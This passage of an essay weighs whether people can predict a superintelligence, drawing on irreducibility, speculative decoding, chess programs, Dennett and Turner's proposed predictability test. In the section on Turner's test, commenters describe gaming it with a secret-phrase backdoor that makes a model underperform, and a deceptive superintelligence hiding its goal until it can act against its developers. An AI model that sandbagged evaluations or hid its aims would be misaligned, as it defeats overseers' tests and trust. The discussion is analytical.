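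Irreducibility is hard to turn into a theorem about minds, partly because the idea is imprecise. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram gives examples of it but no exact formal definition, and proposes a modified version. Any definition must specify how much computation a method has to save to count as a shortcut.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) discusses how extra tapes can save time on Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on tapes. A machine with one tape can do the work of a machine with several in about the square of the time, so extra tapes could reduce a trillion steps to about a million at best. This saving comes from better equipment, not from insight into the system. If the definition of irreducibility counted it as a shortcut, irreducibility would be much rarer.

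In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) also argues that anyone trying to predict the history of a field like AI as a whole faces computational irreducibility. He still discusses the future of AI at length, as a snapshot of his current thinking. Because he holds that simple rules are enough to produce irreducible behaviour, his caution depends little on how clever AI systems may become.

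Some critics of *interpretability*, the attempt to understand a neural network by examining its internal workings, argue that a highly capable AI system and its surroundings will probably form an irreducible system, as an ecosystem does. The most efficient way to find out what the AI would do in a particular environment would then be to run it there, not to study its internals. They expect coarse models, such as those of game theory, to give more reliable predictions, though only about a limited range of things.

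This argument is strongest against attempts to predict everything a network will do from its internal workings. Researchers often want to know something more modest, such as whether a network stores a certain fact or has a hidden tendency to deceive its users. Irreducibility doesn't rule that out, just as a biologist can tell that an animal is venomous without being able to predict its next movement. Someone who can see an unfinished calculation may also learn its likely result before the final output appears.

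The critics cite the Human Brain Project, a European research effort that they say made only marginal progress towards a causally accurate model of the brain. But neuroscientists could not measure most of the brain's connections, whereas developers can read every number in a neural network. The critics accept that this access makes the work easier but doubt that it solves the basic problem. Whether they are right depends on how irreducible neural networks are in the respects that matter, and the comparison with ecosystems doesn't establish that.

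Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed irreducibility in November 2024, during a debate of more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the episode summary in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, chiefly because its goals may diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged risks but stressed the need to understand the fundamental nature of computational systems, and he questioned whether AI would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. The blog post New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) describes much of the earlier conversation as tangential but says the two men found common ground by the fourth hour.

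Wolfram and Yudkowsky seem to have disagreed partly about what needed predicting. In *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, a listener reports Wolfram's suggestion that an AI might understand physics in a way alien to people but equally valid, and that it would still look to people as though it were obeying their physics. The listener thought this conceded the important point, because people could then ask in their own terms whether the AI would kill them. A commenter complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument didn't seem to depend on it, though the commenter wasn't sure.

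Irreducibility alone supports neither optimism nor alarm, because someone who can't work out what an AI will do can't promise that it will be harmless or show that it will be deadly. To support either conclusion, both men would need to say which features of the AI's behaviour are predictable despite the irreducible detail.

### Is a superintelligence a hard case?

The hard cases in Legg's theorem and the time hierarchy theorem do the opposite of what a predictor predicts. A real mind could behave like that if it knew the prediction and had a reason to defy it. For example, a general who learns that the enemy expects an attack at dawn may attack at midnight. Aaronson points out that Alice must not tell Bob her predictions in advance, although she can seal them in an envelope for him to open afterwards. Forecasters usually publish what they expect of superintelligent systems, so those systems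 may be able to read it. But defying a prediction can conflict with a mind's other goals. A superintelligence that was trying to win a chess match would hardly lose on purpose just to make a prediction of its victory wrong.

Wolfram gives another reason to doubt that minds are hard to predict in every respect. He thinks brains and neural networks do something "distinctly weaker" than computation in general. A human brain turns signals from a few million sensors into a small number of decisions, so many different inputs must lead to the same decision. Most of the activity in between may be irreducible, but he thinks a much simpler thread of conscious thought emerges from it, which people can describe using concepts. If a superintelligence is anything like this, a predictor could ignore much of its internal detail without losing what matters for premise 3.

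A person predicting a superintelligence would still need to know which details to ignore, and mathematics offers little help. To establish the strong reading of premise 5, someone would have to prove that a particular superintelligence has no predictive shortcut simple enough for a human to use. Mathematicians can seldom prove such things even about small programs they fully understand. For example, no one has proved that the hash functions in everyday use are hard to reverse.

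The weak reading doesn't need a proof of this kind. The chess engine example shows that a person may be unable to run a program that she could easily store, and a superintelligence would presumably perform far more computation than a chess engine does in a minute. Unless she has a shortcut, she can't follow its thoughts in detail before the answer is due. How much this limits her depends on what she wants to know. A superintelligence running a laboratory might choose each experiment by a calculation that nobody could shorten, but still predictably order more test tubes whenever supplies ran low.

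## How well small models predict large ones

Nobody can test premise 3 on a superintelligence, but engineers routinely test something similar on language models. Large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model that predicts a large one well can save much of the running time. Engineers measure how often the small model chooses the same next word as the large one, and how much worse it does when their choices differ.

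### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To produce each token, a large model does calculations with billions of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers speed this up with *speculative decoding*, which *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) describes roughly as follows.

1. A small, fast model reads the text so far and drafts the next few tokens.
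2. The large model checks all the drafted tokens in a single pass.
3. It accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, and puts a token of its own there.
4. The small model starts drafting again from the corrected text.

Under *greedy decoding*, the large model always picks its most probable token. It accepts a token drafted by the small model only if it would have picked the same one, so the acceptance rate measures how often the small model correctly predicts the large one.

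Models can also choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If the large model gives a drafted token probability *p* and the small model gives it *q*, the large model accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger than *q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the small model does. For example, suppose the large model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, while the small model gives each 50%. The large model accepts every "yes" and 60% of the "no"s, and replaces the rejected "no"s with "yes". The result is "yes" 70% of the time, the same as if the large model had worked alone. It accepts 80% of the drafts, which is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities (50% for "yes" plus 30% for "no").

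Acceptance rates vary a great deal. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured them on school maths problems, with software that companies use to run language models. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) used competition maths, which requires much longer answers. *SimpleTool* (2026) covers function calls, the short structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) compared several kinds of task using an older pair of models.

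| Small model (parameters) | Large model (parameters) | Task | Acceptance or agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70 billion | School maths | 75% | Liu and colleagues |
| 0.6 billion | 8 billion | School maths | 81% | Liu and colleagues |
| 0.5 billion | 14 billion | Function calls | 94–95% | *SimpleTool* |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | Competition maths | 91–94% | Meng |
| 1.1 billion | 7 billion | Chat | 57% | Abdellatif |
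| 1.1 billion | 7 billion | Algebra | 52% | Abdellatif |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Meng left out the problems on which the large model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space, and Abdellatif's averages include the small model's second and third choices as well as its first. But how well a small model predicts a large one clearly depends on more than their relative sizes. A model with a seventieth of its target's parameters had 75% of its tokens accepted, while one with about a sixth had little more than half accepted.

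How well a small model predicts a large one depends on the task. Function calls are easier to predict because their fixed format leaves few real choices. Familiar phrasing can also help. In Abdellatif's tests, the large model spread its probability over more words in chat than in algebra, yet the small model predicted it better in chat. He suggests that both models had learned the same fillers and stock openings. Shared training also helps, since agreement fell when Meng replaced the small model with one of the same size from a different family.

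Many systems use drafters that are smaller still. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are typically 1–5% of the target's size. With six targets of 8 to 685 billion parameters, the paper's best greedy results averaged 2.8 to 4.8 tokens per round, including one that the target always supplies. But engineers build these drafters into the target, where the drafters can read its internal state, so the results are poor evidence about what an outsider could predict.

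Samarin and colleagues also show that what a small model loses depends on its training objective. In a toy example, they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The curve overlapped the distribution by 50.2% under the usual objective and by 60.2% when trained directly for overlap. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) similarly treats acceptance as a better guide to a drafter's quality than general language ability alone. A compressed model that performs badly may therefore be keeping the wrong details, and keeping better ones could improve it without making it bigger.

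A small model with a high acceptance rate may still be unable to predict a whole answer. The large model corrects it after every miss, so it never has to predict more than a few tokens ahead. If its misses were independent, a small model that matched 94% of tokens would match a hundred in a row only about 0.2% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for Deep Blue's moves.

### Which tokens the small model gets wrong

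*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) examined how well a small model predicts a large one, using two models from DeepSeek's R1 family with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The large model answered 2,094 questions in about 7.6 million tokens. At every point, the small model read the large model's text so far and predicted the next token. It chose a different token only 10.8% of the time. Those misses would matter little if they were all trivial.

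Where the two models' tokens differed, the large model completed the sentence twice, once from its own token and once from the small model's. A third model then compared the two sentences. It labelled the difference *neutral* if the meaning, logic and conclusion stayed the same, as when one model writes "let us" and the other "let's". Otherwise, it labelled it *divergent*. In one divergent example, the large model writes that squaring 9999 is hard and rewrites the problem, while the small model would have started writing out the answer.

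Divergent tokens made up 4.9% of all tokens and about 46% of those that differed, so nearly half of the small model's misses changed the course of the reasoning. The share of all tokens that were divergent was 2.8% in maths, 4.7% in coding and 9.7% in question answering.

The labels are approximate. A divergent token is not always a mistake, since someone who squares 9999 directly can still get the right answer. The third model also judged just one sentence at a time, so it could have missed a difference that mattered only several paragraphs later.

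The small model was nevertheless much less accurate. On three sets of hard questions in maths, coding and science, it averaged 10% and the large model 50%, even though the two agreed on 89% of tokens. Long answers help to explain this gap. On the maths questions, the large model wrote about 15,000 tokens per answer. If 2.8% of those were divergent, the small model would have had more than 400 chances to depart from the large model's reasoning, with nothing to correct it.

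Fu and colleagues then let the small model write most of each answer and used the large model only where the two seemed likely to diverge. The combination averaged 46%, with the large model supplying only 11–15% of the tokens. So most of the small model's shortfall came from a small part of the text. This result is more encouraging for saving computing power than for predicting the large model, because the large model still had to write that part.

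A separate network with 56 million parameters determined when to call the large model, without access to the large model's output. It relied partly on how spread out the small model's probabilities were. Their entropy, a measure of this spread, averaged 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere. A predictor may therefore be able to identify its unreliable predictions, even when it can't improve them. The network was trained on millions of tokens for which Fu and colleagues already had the large model's choice, and nobody has a comparable record for a superintelligence.

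Meng found that misses were more common on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which often mark where a model reconsiders its approach. Under greedy decoding, the small model matched the large one on 74.7% of these words, compared with at least 93% of numbers and mathematical operators. The small model from a different family matched on 36.7% of these words. Fu and colleagues' system also used the large model more often at the beginning and end of each stretch of thought.

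The length of the reasoning mattered much less. Other researchers had reported that acceptance falls as an answer gets longer, but in Meng's tests it was slightly higher in the second half of an answer than in the first. Meng attributes 30–45% of this rise to the larger share of numbers and operators in the later text. The small model's errors could not build up because it was always reading the large model's words.

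Some of the misses exaggerate how much the models differ. Suppose the large model gives "wait" 51% and "so" 49%, and the small model has them the other way round. Under greedy decoding they will always choose different words, although their probabilities overlap by 98%. When Meng's models chose tokens at random, the overlap at words like "wait" was 78.8%, but the small model's token matched the large model's most likely token only 62.5% of the time. Sharma proves that when the large model gives one token a much higher probability than the others, the small model's probabilities can be further off without changing its choice.

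Near-ties are still a problem for a predictor if they have large consequences. A hiker may hesitate between two paths that look equally good but lead to different valleys. A friend who knows her well can predict that she will hesitate, but not which valley she will end up in that night.

Meng also tried to improve the small model by training it on about 10,000 of the large model's correct solutions. One version weighted every token equally, another gave extra weight to reflective words, and a third gave extra weight to points of high uncertainty. Equal weighting did no better overall than the original small model, and neither of the other versions raised the average number of accepted tokens above the equal version's. Meng thinks the large model's choices at these points may be inherently variable but notes that the experiment doesn't establish this. The results do suggest that seeing more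 of a target's past reasoning may not be enough to predict where it will change direction.

### Agreement and strength in chess and Go

Board games allow a similar comparison, since a program can imitate a stronger player closely and still lose to it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, was an early example. Its neural network proposed moves in a game of Go, and a search then explored many possible continuations before the program chose one. During training, the network learned to predict the move that the search would favour. The network alone needed less computation than the search, but it played far worse than the full program.

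DeepMind used each improved network to guide the next round of searches, which made the searches stronger too. The network was therefore trained to predict searches that already used everything it had learned. The efficiency version of premise 4 describes this situation, in which a capable mind has already adopted any shortcut that would make it predictable. AlphaGo Zero fits that description because its designers had built the shortcut into the program.

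Its successor AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero brought the same combination to chess. In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared both programs, each with and without search, to a transformer that never searches. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and this one had up to 270 million parameters. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluated the positions and moves in 10 million games, which gave the transformer about 15 billion data points to learn from.

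In fast games against humans on the website Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Chess has far too many positions for the network to have memorised the answers, so it must have learned patterns that replace much of Stockfish's search. But they conclude that perfect distillation, meaning a complete transfer of Stockfish's ability into the network, is "still beyond reach".

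This result is evidence that a predictor can be good without repeating all of its target's steps, since the transformer plays better than almost every human without doing any search. Whether it is good enough depends on its use. A club player who wanted a strong opponent would hardly notice the difference between the transformer and Stockfish, but someone who needed Stockfish's exact move in a difficult position couldn't rely on the transformer.

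### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

The predictors so far have been weaker than their targets, but even a capable predictor might fail because it doesn't know the target well enough. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether one language model can predict another's behaviour as well as that model predicts its own. If a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally capable model with the same evidence, it would seem to have some access to its own workings that the other model lacked. The paper's conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that language models "can learn about themselves by introspection".

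If this is right, human forecasters might get around compression by asking the target mind what it was going to do. They would have to decide whether to believe the answer. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead them would be well placed to do so, and even an honest one could be mistaken about itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about models' knowledge of language. It also notes that a model may predict itself best for a reason unrelated to introspection. Suppose one model has learned mainly from British text and another from American. The British model will be better than the American one at predicting that the British model will write "colour", simply because it tends to expect British spelling everywhere. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to compare models that are otherwise very similar.

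The same paper notes that in earlier work, models showed strong signs of introspection only after further training for it. It is unclear whether a model without such training could introspect, and researchers still disagree about this. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites both *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* and *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check*.

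Even an exact copy can be an imperfect predictor. Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 requests to the same 8-billion-parameter model several times, without speculative decoding or deliberate randomness. The average length of its answers ranged from 674 to 737 tokens, depending on how many requests the computer handled at once. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and dividing up the work differently can change the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

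Engineers can reduce this practical problem by fixing the order of the calculations. But it means someone who wants to know exactly what an AI system will write may need to copy the conditions in which it runs as well as its program.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Future small models may match large models that today's small models can't. The computing power needed to match a given language model has fallen, as it did for Deep Blue, although the trend is hard to measure because models soon reach the top scores on most tests and researchers then move on to harder ones.

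Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by combining many tests into a single scale that measures both model ability and test difficulty. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. They also use the scale to estimate how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and their rates are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Such estimates usually concern the computation needed to train a model to a given level, while Premise 4 is about the computation needed to run one, which can fall at a different rate.

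Fu and colleagues' results show how much the computation needed to run a model can vary, even within one family. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter version averaged 43% on the three sets of questions, and the 32-billion version averaged 50%. Fu and colleagues' combined system scored slightly higher than the 14-billion version while using an average of 5.6 billion parameters per token.

Reductions in the computation needed for a given ability weaken the efficiency version of premise 4 for the same reason that Deep Blue's wastefulness did. If engineers can later get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, the original system missed a shortcut. The first minds to surpass people may also miss shortcuts, especially if their builders are in a hurry.

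However, a system that has the same ability but uses less compute isn't necessarily a model of the same mind, just as modern chess programs aren't models of Deep Blue. To model the original system, it would have to reach the same conclusions, including the same mistakes, and test scores can't show whether it would.

A small model that predicted a large one would still be far too slow for a person to run by hand, as would the chess engine on a phone. Someone who used each of the 1.5 billion parameters in the smallest DeepSeek model just once, at one per second, would need more than 47 years to produce a single token.

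Further progress could reduce the gap, but perhaps not soon enough. Suppose the computation needed to match a particular superintelligence halved every year. If the superintelligence used a million times as much computation as a human brain, it would take about twenty years before a system using only as much as one brain could match it. Even then, people could not load that system into their heads. The superintelligence could also use the same improvements to become more capable.

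### Turner's test of predictability

Governments could refuse to allow powerful models that people can't predict. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a test for this in 2023 in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. A government would give developers varied prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about 2042. The developers would have to predict, without running their model, the probabilities it would give to possible next tokens. They could use other AI systems to help, but only ones they could predict to the same standard. They would pass if their average error was small enough.

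Turner hoped that developers would have to understand a model thoroughly to predict it so closely. Companies would also have a reason to build more predictable models and to pay for research into how they work. He recognised that the test was extremely strict. Even a model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, less than a two-hundredth the size of the smaller model in *R2R*, would probably take serious effort to predict this closely.

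Turner argues that a model people could simulate by hand would still be useful, because developers might slowly predict a few hundred of its outputs to gain permission to run it millions of times. The predictions would be approximate, and the prompts would not cover everything the model had memorised. His test therefore requires a lossy model of the AI, which may be very slow to use. This is much less than premise 3 requires, but far more than anyone can provide for a large system.

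Commenters suggested ways to cheat. A developer could train a model to behave stupidly unless the prompt included a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised emissions tests. Or a developer could push the model's outputs towards a simple table of which words tend to follow which, and use the table to make the predictions. Turner was concerned about the secret phrase but thought pushing the outputs towards a table would badly damage the model's performance.

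A more basic objection was that developers might predict a model well without understanding it. One commenter imagined a deceptive superintelligence that predicted web text only to serve a hidden goal. Developers could predict its outputs by assuming it was a nearly perfect predictor of web text and building the best text predictor they could, but they would learn nothing about its goal. Their predictions would fail without warning once the system saw a good opportunity to act against them.

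Turner agreed that passing the test would not establish that a model was safe, and he withdrew his earlier claim that it would. But he still thought the predictions would reveal something. He imagined developers predicting a series of gradually larger models, and doing so throughout training, so they would not begin with a finished superintelligence. He also doubted that language models simply predict web text. Knowing common word patterns might help developers predict a model's outputs, but he expected that beyond a certain accuracy they would need to understand its internal workings, because its exact probabilities carry information about those workings.

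He was unsure how much information the probabilities carry, and he accepted that the test might not distinguish between several algorithms that could produce nearly the same probabilities on 200 prompts. He therefore suggested another version, in which developers would predict what happens after someone alters the model's internal activity, for example by switching off some of its components. Statistics about web text would not be enough to pass this version, because the altered model would no longer produce its usual text.

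In March 2024, Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed the proposal because he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims until it could safely pursue its own. If he is right, the commenter's example is also less worrying, but that leaves open how much developers could learn about a model by predicting its outputs.

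## Predicting the result without the moves

Turner's test would have required developers to predict an AI's output almost token by token. The passenger on the way to the airport has a model of the driver that is very good for predicting where the car will stop, even though it is bad for predicting the turns.

### Bars that survive the noise

In *Real Patterns* (1991), an essay on whether beliefs really exist, the philosopher Dennett printed six rectangles of dots. Each started as ten rows of ninety dots, with every row alternating ten black dots and ten white ones to form five black bars. Dennett's program then flipped some of the dots at random. It flipped 1% of them in one rectangle, 10% in another, 25% in two more, 33% in the fifth and 50% in the sixth. At 50%, every dot is as likely to be black as white, and nobody can see any bars.

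Dennett could send someone an exact copy of a rectangle by listing all 900 dots, at one bit each, or by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. By a standard result in information theory, the exceptions take about 73 bits on average when 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10%, 730 at 25% and 823 at 33%. At 50% they take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found it. The bars are therefore real in five of the rectangles, including the one with a third of its dots wrong. Patterns come in degrees. The website Geometry Matters shows six checkerboards by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 KB before compression. The cleanest compresses to 1 KB, the next to 19 KB, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all.

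Someone who doesn't care which dots are wrong can send a much shorter message, such as "five bars, a quarter of the dots wrong". The receiver then has a lossy model, and how useful it is depends on what she wants to know. She can say how many bars there are. If she guesses the colour of a single dot from the bars, she will be right 75% of the time. If she redraws the whole rectangle from the bars, the chance that every dot is right is 0.75⁹⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹¹².

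The answers differ so much because errors combine in different ways. A copy of the rectangle is wrong if any dot is wrong, just as a prediction of a whole chess game is wrong if any move is. The number of bars doesn't depend on any particular dot, so hundreds of errors leave it unchanged. A lossy model can therefore reliably predict whatever stays the same when the missing details vary.

Dennett also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones bets on the bars alone and allows for being wrong a third of the time. Brown has noticed some order in the exceptions and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown predicts better, but each prediction takes him a lot of work, and Jones may earn more by placing many more bets at good odds. Both are using a real pattern, since betting on an imaginary one would not make them rich.

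A real pattern can still be hard to find. Dennett points out that if he split the dots of the rectangle with 10% noise into groups of four and wrote each group as a hexadecimal digit, people could hardly tell the result from a random string. Similarly, a superintelligence's behaviour might have a short description that no human would recognise. A forecaster needs the behaviour to also fit one of the patterns that people are good at finding.

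### Treating something as an agent

People are very good at finding goals, and they can use those goals to predict behavior. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this method the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

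Dennett contrasts this with two other methods. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner relies on physics. Someone who predicts when an alarm clock will ring relies on what its makers designed it to do, and doesn't need to know whether it contains brass wheels or a chip. The second method fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and predicting what the clock will do then requires physics.

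The intentional stance can save an enormous amount of work. Dennett notes that someone could in principle build a computer out of gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life and have it play chess against itself. To predict its next move from the rules for cells, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or around a billion billion updates. Instead, she could look for White's best move and predict that. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might break the computer mid-game.

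The stance is useful only where it yields predictions that the predictor didn't already have. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, so a critic may suspect that it fits everything and predicts nothing. Dennett raises this worry himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. If the lectern believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He replies that everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, and had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit.

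*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a different defence, arguing that explanations in terms of wants reveal groupings that a chemical explanation would miss. A dog scratching at a cupboard and a dog whining beside the dinner table use quite different muscles, but both are doing what they think will get them food. Someone who knows this can predict that the first dog will try something else if the cupboard stays shut.

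Even with people, the stance works better for some questions than for others. Dennett thinks that in a typical chess position it narrows the options to perhaps half a dozen plausible moves, and often can't choose between those. It can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but someone who knows the trader may be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today. Dennett counts this vagueness as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details doesn't fail when the details change.

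### The Martians who predict everything

Dennett develops this point with an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who can use physics to calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without needing to think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. To them, people might seem no more than complicated thermostats.

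Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they don't see that he could have used other movements, or another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market, so they can't tell which details mattered.

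He then has a Martian compete with an Earthling. They both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Martian can't understand how the Earthling predicted this without knowing about the junction.

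The Earthling didn't need to know where other cars would come from, because Mr. Gardner would watch out for them. If the road had been closed, he would have taken another. Working around obstacles makes an agent's route harder to predict, because the route then depends on every obstacle. But it makes the destination easier to predict, because few obstacles will stop the agent.

A Martian could learn this too, by repeating his calculation with other drivers, roads and traffic until he noticed that the wine nearly always arrived. He would just need far more calculation than the Earthling did. Dennett's story is therefore better evidence that the pattern exists than it is for the claim that physics could never reveal it. A person forecasting a superintelligence is in the Earthling's position. She can't calculate the details, so she has to rely on patterns she can use without them.

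### What a belief in Kasparov's skill predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky discusses what it means to believe that a player is brilliant without being able to predict his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two men apart by their moves. He can only guess that each will play the best move he himself can find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both.

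Because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he puts more probability on the game ending in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov than on a draw or a win for Mr. G. There are an enormous number of such positions, and he has no idea which will come up. But the prediction can still turn out to be false, so it has some content.

Chess ratings make such beliefs precise. Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points over many games, with a draw counting as half a point. If Kasparov scored only four points in ten games against Mr. G, anyone who believed Kasparov was 200 points stronger would have to reconsider.

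Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that this kind of forecast leaves out the steps leading to the result. An astronomer must start with the present positions of the planets and work forward to predict precisely where Mars will be next year. Yudkowsky can predict where a drive will end without knowing where it starts. He suggests that the same holds for *optimization processes* in general, meaning processes that steer towards some kinds of result and away from others. Natural selection is his other example. A biologist may be fairly sure that bacteria will become resistant to a drug that doctors overuse, without knowing which mutation will cause it.

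### Why a surprising move is bad news for the opponent

According to Arbital, people who think about a sufficiently intelligent program become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, and it is compatible with Vinge's Principle. It sounds paradoxical because the outcome of a chess game, for example, depends only on the moves.

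RandomBlue is a player that draws each move at random from somebody's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. Suppose a club player is about to play Deep Blue, and at each of its 40 moves she gives a 5% probability to a move that looks to her like a losing blunder. If RandomBlue plays instead, using her probabilities, the chance that it makes at least one of these moves is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so she can reasonably hope to win.

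She gave Deep Blue the same probabilities at every move, so she should also expect it to play at least one such move about 87% of the time. Yet she is nearly certain that it will beat her, because if Deep Blue plays such a move, she will suspect that she was wrong to think it was bad. If RandomBlue plays one, she will instead think that the random number generator has landed on a bad move.

People reason like this about antiques. If a dealer offers £200 for a vase that its owner was about to throw away, the owner should wonder what the dealer has noticed. The owner would learn nothing about the vase's value if a child picked it at random.

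To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 95% of the moves that look losing to the club player really do lose, and the other 5% are the best on the board. Suppose also that Deep Blue always plays such a move when it is the best, and plays it only once in a thousand times when it loses. She should then expect Deep Blue to play such a move about 5.1% of the time, almost always because it is good. RandomBlue plays it equally often, whether or not it is good. Treating the 40 moves as independent gives these figures.

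| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the move that looks losing, each turn | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Chance that the move really loses, once played | 2% | 95% |
| Chance of at least one real blunder in 40 moves | 4% | 86% |

The club player also learns from a move she did not expect. Arbital notes that Deep Blue must have estimated that this move was better than every alternative, including the one she expected. Her favourite may have been worse than she thought, but more often the unexpected move was better than she thought, because it had to beat all the others as well.

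A surprising move can be evidence that the player who makes it will lose. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises* described an early version of RandomBlue, which used his own guesses about Kasparov's moves instead of the club player's guesses about Deep Blue's. One commenter pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random also makes many surprising moves, and that each one makes a sensible player more confident of beating him. Whether a surprise raises or lowers the player's confidence depends on what she already believes about her opponent.

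### How an imitation loses

Commenters on the 2008 post also disagreed about why the imitator would lose. Yudkowsky had written that the imitator would sometimes open with a dreadful move that the real Kasparov would never play. Some readers objected that if he was sure Kasparov would never play the move, he should assign it a probability of zero, so the imitator would never play it either.

They are right about certainty, but a careful forecaster rarely has good reason to be certain, and small probabilities add up. If a position has thirty bad moves and she gives each a 0.1% chance, the imitator will play one of them 3% of the time. Over 40 such positions, it will play at least one bad move in about 70% of games.

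Rounding the small probabilities down to zero is also risky. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a statistical model that assigns a probability to every legal move, based on the player's skill and on strong chess programs' evaluations of the moves. An expanded version fitted the data far more sharply than the original, but it gave almost no chance to some moves that players then made. The model also depends on programs that play better than the people it predicts. No such program exists for the world's strongest player, human or machine.

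Another commenter proposed that Kasparov himself state, for every position, how likely he would be to play each move. An imitator that picked its moves with those probabilities would easily beat most people, but someone predicted in reply that it would lose to Kasparov because it would sometimes make mistakes. An imitator of this kind would play as well as the original only if the original were a perfect player who was always certain of the right move.

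A third explanation was that a player who draws from several plausible moves may start one plan and then switch to another, which could add to the damage. One reader objected that most chess programs kept no plan from one move to the next and still competed with the best humans.

### Why only a limited reasoner can think this way

The club player gives Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probabilities at every move but different chances of winning. This is a contradiction in standard probability theory. If two opponents have the same probability of making each move in every position, then against the same replies they have the same probability of playing each complete game, and therefore the same probability of winning.

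The contradiction arises because the theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows. No real reasoner does. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, give the example of the googolth digit of pi. The rules of arithmetic settle whether it is odd or even, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated it will put the chance that it is odd at 50%.

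The club player is in the same situation with a move that looks losing. The rules of chess determine whether it loses, and she knows the rules, but she can't work out all their consequences. Her 95% is a guess about those consequences. Deep Blue's choice gives her evidence about them, much as a mathematician's bet on the digit of pi would if the mathematician had calculated it. RandomBlue's choice gives her no evidence, because it combines her own guesses with a random number.

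If she could work out every consequence of the rules, she would know for certain whether each move lost. She would have nothing to learn about chess from Deep Blue, and a 5% probability of a losing move would reduce either player's chance of winning equally. To expect better results from Deep Blue than from RandomBlue, she would have to give Deep Blue's losing moves a lower probability. But RandomBlue would use the same lower probabilities, so the two would still have the same chance of winning.

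Ordinary people come close to this ideal in noughts and crosses. Suppose an adult has two noughts in a row and it is her opponent's turn. If she gives a 5% probability to the opponent leaving the row open without winning first, she must give at least a 5% probability to winning, because she knows she would then complete the row. She can't assume that a clever opponent would have a deep reason for leaving it open, since no such reason exists within the rules.

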